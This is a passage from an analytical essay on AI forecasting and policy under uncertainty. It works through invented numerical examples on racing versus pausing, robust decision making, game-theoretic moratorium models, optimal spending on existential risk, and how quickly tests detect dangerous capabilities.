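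Comparing this model with Whitfill and Wu's shows a larger effect of structure. In theirs, a σ below 1 nearly rules out lasting acceleration on fixed chips, whereas Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 and gets an explosion in about half of the runs. But σ describes a different bottleneck in each model. In Whitfill and Wu's it is a shortage of chips for experiments, which better algorithms may not relieve, while in Tadepalli's it is the work that only people can do, which AI gradually takes over. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and it represents AI with better research judgement than the best people only as a gain in efficiency. Either simplification could affect the result more than varying σ across its whole range.

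### Using more than one model

A modeller who is unsure about an equation can sometimes write a more general one that includes the rival versions as special cases. For example, dA/dt = kA^r (log A)^s includes both the power law and Ord's logarithmic case. When r is exactly 1, there is a singularity only if s is above 1. Drawing s at random includes uncertainty about the equation in the results, but no available data could determine s, so the share of runs with a singularity would mostly reflect the range the modeller chose. This method also covers only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

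Running a model backwards takes little effort and exposed the faulty formula in the AI 2027 model, but passing this check proves little. After the correction, the accelerating curve matched past time horizons much better. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* attributes this largely to luck, because the forecasters hadn't checked the match before publishing.

Forecasters can also run several models and combine them. They could weight the models by past accuracy, as in Epoch's test, but accuracy over six months is weak evidence about which curve will hold for ten years. They could instead set the weights by judgement, as the AI Futures Project did with its curves for time horizon, but the headline date can then be very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model spreads its forecast evenly over 2027 and 2028 and another spreads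 it evenly from 2038 to 2041. The combined median is late 2028 if the first model gets 55 percent of the weight, and spring 2038 if it gets 45 percent. Hardly anyone could defend a weight to within ten points, so in a case like this it is better to publish the two forecasts side by side.

Publishing the disagreement between models does not give readers a probability range, because nobody chose the models as a fair sample of the possible ones. Even where the models agree, they could all be wrong in the same direction, because many of them share the research equation, METR's measurements and a small group of authors who read one another's work.

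Some measurements would help whichever curve is right. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A firm lower limit on that time would rule out a singularity under any equation in which each round adds a finite amount. It might not rule out much else, because if each round took at least a month and at most doubled efficiency, efficiency could still rise 4,096-fold in a year.

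## Whether the ranking of policies survives the uncertainty

Forecasts of AI progress can be wrong by decades, but choosing a policy only requires knowing how the options compare, which can be much clearer than the forecast.

### Racing or slowing down

Suppose a government must choose between racing ahead with AI and slowing it down. Takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, could be fast or slow. The table shows invented numbers for the loss in each case, counting accidents, defeat by a rival and delayed benefits.

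| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 5 |
| Slow down | 13 | 9 |

If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the expected loss is 5 + 15p from racing and 9 + 4p from slowing down. The two are equal when p is about 36 percent, and above that slowing down is better. A government that knows only that p is between 40 and 90 percent can therefore rank the options, but one that has narrowed p to between 30 and 40 percent can't, because that range includes values on both sides of 36 percent.

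The ranking can also depend on the decision rule. At p = 30 percent, racing has an expected loss of 9.5 and slowing down 10.2, so racing is slightly better on average. An option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. Racing has a regret of 7 if takeoff is fast, and slowing down has a regret of 4 if takeoff is slow. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would therefore slow down. This rule, known as minimax regret, is useful when people can't agree on a probability. Its weakness is that it ignores probability, so a government following it would slow down even if the chance of a fast takeoff were one in a million.

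The *value of information* is how much the expected loss would fall if the government could learn something before choosing. If it knew the speed of takeoff, it would slow down in the fast case and race in the slow one. At p = 30 percent, this would reduce its expected loss by 2.1 units, to 7.4. A test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 1.1 units, and one that is right less than 57 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the government would race whatever the result.

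If the losses from slowing down were lower, at 8.5 and 4.5, slowing down would be the best policy at every probability, and learning about takeoff would have no value for this decision.

A modeller could still miss this by simulating each policy with its own random draws. Some comparisons would then set racing in a slow takeoff against slowing down in a fast one. At p = 30 percent, this would happen 21 percent of the time, and racing would wrongly appear better each time, because the ranges of possible losses overlap (5 to 20 units for racing and 4.5 to 8.5 for slowing down). Modellers should therefore run every policy on the same parameter draws and record the difference in each run.

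### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for making decisions like this under "deep uncertainty". RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines this as a situation in which the parties don't know, or don't agree on, the best model or the likelihood of future events. Lempert argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that relying on predictions in such a situation can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

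Robust decision making starts with a plan and not with a forecast. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, which Lempert and colleagues published in 2006, describes three steps that analysts repeat:

- They propose strategies that might work in many futures.
- They simulate many futures and look for clusters in which a strategy does badly.
- They work out what it would cost to protect the strategy against those failures.

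In the invented example, racing fails when takeoff is fast, which suggests a third option: race, but prepare to slow down at the first sign of a fast takeoff. Suppose this plan loses 15 units if takeoff is fast and 6 if it is slow. Its expected loss is then lower than that of either original option whenever p is between 17 and 60 percent, and its largest regret is only 2.

However, the plan depends on a timely warning. If the warning comes too late, the government has paid for preparations it can't use, and the loss in a fast takeoff is 21. At p = 30 percent, the plan beats racing only if the chance of a timely warning is above 56 percent.

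Applications to AI policy are rare. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal for a software project or consultancy, would generate tens of thousands of scenarios and test think tanks' plans against them. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and warns that when companies and governments keep their progress secret, warning signs may appear only when it is already time to act. Wilmes's simulation of an arms race in autonomous weapons uses some of the same steps. It compares policies over thousands of runs and searches for the conditions that lead to a race.

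Other work recommends the approach but does not apply it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use it to decide which emergency capabilities to build, choosing those that are valuable in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

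Climate researchers have also applied the idea to uncertainty about the equations themselves. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 model structures from published work. For each structure, it finds the policy that does best on average over the uncertain parameters. It then tests all of these policies in every structure and picks the one with the smallest maximum regret. Researchers could do the same for AI, but the result would be less informative because so many models of AI progress share the same research equation.

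### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each state would do better by racing, even if all would be better off if they all stopped. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when this is true. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. One of them eventually builds superintelligence, and a state that races is more likely to be first. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both states.

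A safe win is worth 1. The model then has four parameters:

- C is the harm from losing control. At C = 2, it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing even if the AI is safe, and at W = 0.7 it gets 0.3.
- σ is technological uncertainty, which determines how much luck affects who wins. (It isn't the elasticity of substitution.)
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.

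C has two thresholds. Above the lower one, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, and above the higher one, a state does best to pause even if its rival races. The table gives both thresholds for equally capable states, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. The first three rows also use their settings, and the last lowers the risk from racing to 5 percent.

| W | σ | Risk if the winner raced | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is always best if C is above |
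|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15 percent | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 percent | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The last row shows that a safer race makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because there is less danger to avoid. But it also makes pausing alone easier to justify, because under the model's assumptions a state that takes fewer risks gains less speed.

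A lead makes agreement harder. If W = 1, σ = 0.1 and one state has a lead of 0.1, that state wins 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would keep to a mutual pause at any C above 0.4, but the laggard would do so only above 2.8.

Between the two thresholds, the outcome is stable if both states race or if both pause, so each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At C = 2, with the settings in the first row, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is less than 21 percent likely to race. At C = 4, the limit rises to 69 percent.

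Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against victory, so it can't establish that any state has crossed a threshold. The model also has only two states and a single decision, with no option to continue more carefully.

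A similar model from RAND gives a different answer about pausing alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. A cautious country facing an accelerated one wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating is always the better choice if

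(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.6, so mutual caution becomes stable if c is above 1.6. But no value of c makes caution the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because both countries already incur c once the rival has accelerated, and joining the race does not add to it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger depends on how the *winner* behaved, so a state that pauses alone still has some chance of bringing about a safe outcome. Whether a sufficiently frightened state should ever pause alone therefore depends on an assumption in the equations, and estimating c cannot settle it.

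Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If caution benefits them more in the meantime, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that rivals sabotage each other in a simple version of the game, but that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

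### Does uncertainty favour cooperation?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty is a reason to cooperate. No state can be sure what the next AI systems will do, what its rival has built or stolen, or whether a technical lead would bring military superiority. More intelligence-gathering won't remove these doubts. Even a state that became confident of victory could be in danger, because its rival, expecting to lose, might respond with extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. Drexler thinks the long run is more predictable, because advanced AI should eventually make it possible to verify agreements and to produce defensive weapons in large numbers. He therefore recommends that states start now with cheap joint work on verification, safety standards and defence.

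The moratorium model supports part of this argument. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the outcome of a race depend more on luck, so cutting corners gives less of an advantage, and the level of C at which pausing is always best falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

Uncertainty about a rival's *intentions* has the opposite effect. At C = 2, a state that has no idea whether its rival will race, and so assumes a 50 percent chance that it will, should race. This is the usual argument for racing as a hedge. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that disputes the argument, summarises it as the fear that if we don't build it, they will, and that this would be worse.

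Drexler's proposals don't rule out hedging. According to a note to the essay, a late shift to cooperation is compatible with arms racing in the near and medium term. A state could accept every reason for uncertainty that Drexler gives and still race for several years while preparing to cooperate later. Work on verification is easier to defend, because it could reduce doubts about intentions while leaving each state free to change course. Disclosing capabilities is less safe, because in race models it can increase the danger.

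### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation, calculated how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

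The model assumes a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending during the period can eliminate part of the risk, with diminishing returns. The table gives Jones's parameter ranges and the best level of annual spending, as a share of GDP, when only one parameter changes.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range | Best spending at a lower and a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
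| Extinction risk without spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent | 8.3 percent at 0.5; 23.2 percent at 2 |
| Share of the risk that spending could eliminate | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent | 5.9 percent at 20; 20.8 percent at 80 |
| Part of that share eliminated by one year's GDP | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent | 7.2 percent at 20; 12.5 percent at 80 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 to $15 million | 8.3 percent at 5; 20.2 percent at 15 |
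| Length of the period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years | 16.9 percent at 5; 10.2 percent at 20 |

The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP at the baseline and stays above 5 percent in every row of the table. When all five parameters are drawn at random, the best level averages 8.1 percent over 10 million draws, but it is zero in 33.1 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Zero is best when the risk is very small, such as 0.1 percent, or when several less extreme values occur together, such as a 0.5 percent risk that spending could reduce only slowly and by at most a fifth. None of the single changes in the table is large enough to make zero the best level.

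However, these spending levels are probably much too high, because the model appears to compare the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In Jones's results, this lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

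With the other parameters at their baseline values, correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent. At Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent, optimal spending is zero, and it becomes positive only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

Jones chose 1 percent as a relatively conservative estimate of existential risk. In a survey the paper cites, AI researchers' median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Large spending still makes sense for someone who trusts that survey, but not for someone who accepts 1 percent and counts only people alive today. Giving future generations the modest weight Jones allows triples the value at stake, which would justify spending about 2.7 percent of GDP even at a 1 percent risk.

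The average over the draws is also an average of spending levels that are each best for someone who knows that draw's parameter values, whereas a government has to choose one level without knowing them. After the correction, some spending is justified in roughly one draw in six, but the single level that does best across all the draws is zero.

### Rankings that depend on values

Some rankings reverse when parameters that describe people's preferences, rather than AI, change. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that would bring rapid economic growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who value each percentage rise in income equally would accept a 33 percent risk. People who value each percentage rise less as they get richer would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halves death rates from other causes, this second group would accept about 25 percent.

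Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if people have an average of 40 years left and safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it now would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. Waiting can raise it further if safety research lowers the risk, but people die of other causes in the meantime.

The best delay doesn't rise or fall steadily with the pace of safety research. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model with an initial risk of 50 percent, the results are:

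| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. A government that learned only that safety research was faster than expected wouldn't know whether to lengthen or shorten its wait.

These results count only people alive today. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström objects to this focus and notes that it is uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work found that if future generations count, very long delays can be best when they reduce existential risk. Measuring AI systems could not settle this disagreement over whether to count future generations.

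### Which parameters anyone can measure in time

The table collects the main reversals, with the prospects for measuring the parameter before a government has to act.

| Choice | What reverses the ranking | Where it reverses | Prospects for measuring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or break a mutual pause | Harm from losing control, relative to the gain from winning | 0.8 to 1.6 for equal states in the published settings | Poor, since it is partly a value judgement |
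| Pause or race without an agreement | Chance that the rival races | 21 percent at C = 2 | Moderate, if rivals allow inspections |
| Spend on AI risk or not | Chance of extinction | About 2.4 percent, after the correction | Poor, since there are no past cases to count |
| Pause for safety research or continue | Productivity of safety research | Depends on when the pause starts | Moderate, from tests on known failures |

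Takeoff speed determines which policy ranks best in the invented example, but it is hard to estimate early because steady past growth doesn't reveal it. The clearest evidence would be an acceleration in automated research, and by then a government might have little time to respond.

Plans that wait for a warning sign work only if people can recognise it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that governments revise their assumptions when, for example, AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. But Kwa's wide range for January 2026 showed that estimates of that share are so rough that officials could disagree for months about whether it had passed 50 percent.

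Tests of dangerous capabilities have a built-in delay. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is, because tests can miss an ability but are assumed never to find one that isn't there. If tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance that they have detected the crossing of a threshold is

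1 − e^(−kd)

where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the threshold AI has gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1 and that AI becomes one unit more dangerous every six months. Six months after the crossing, the chance that anyone has noticed is 63 percent. If AI progresses twice as fast, the same chance arrives after three months, but AI is just as far past the threshold, and the government has half as long before it advances another unit.

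A leading developer could pause to find out how productive safety research is, but in Gan's model this is worthwhile only if the knowledge gained each month outweighs that month's danger from the current AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current system has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month and later systems add 20 percentage points of risk in total. The pause then helps only if each month of research cuts that later risk by more than a fortieth.

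The developer also has limited time to measure the productivity of safety research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, whether a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months or 36. The limit hardly changes because the model sets the follower's catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. If the real gap is shorter, the developer would have less time.
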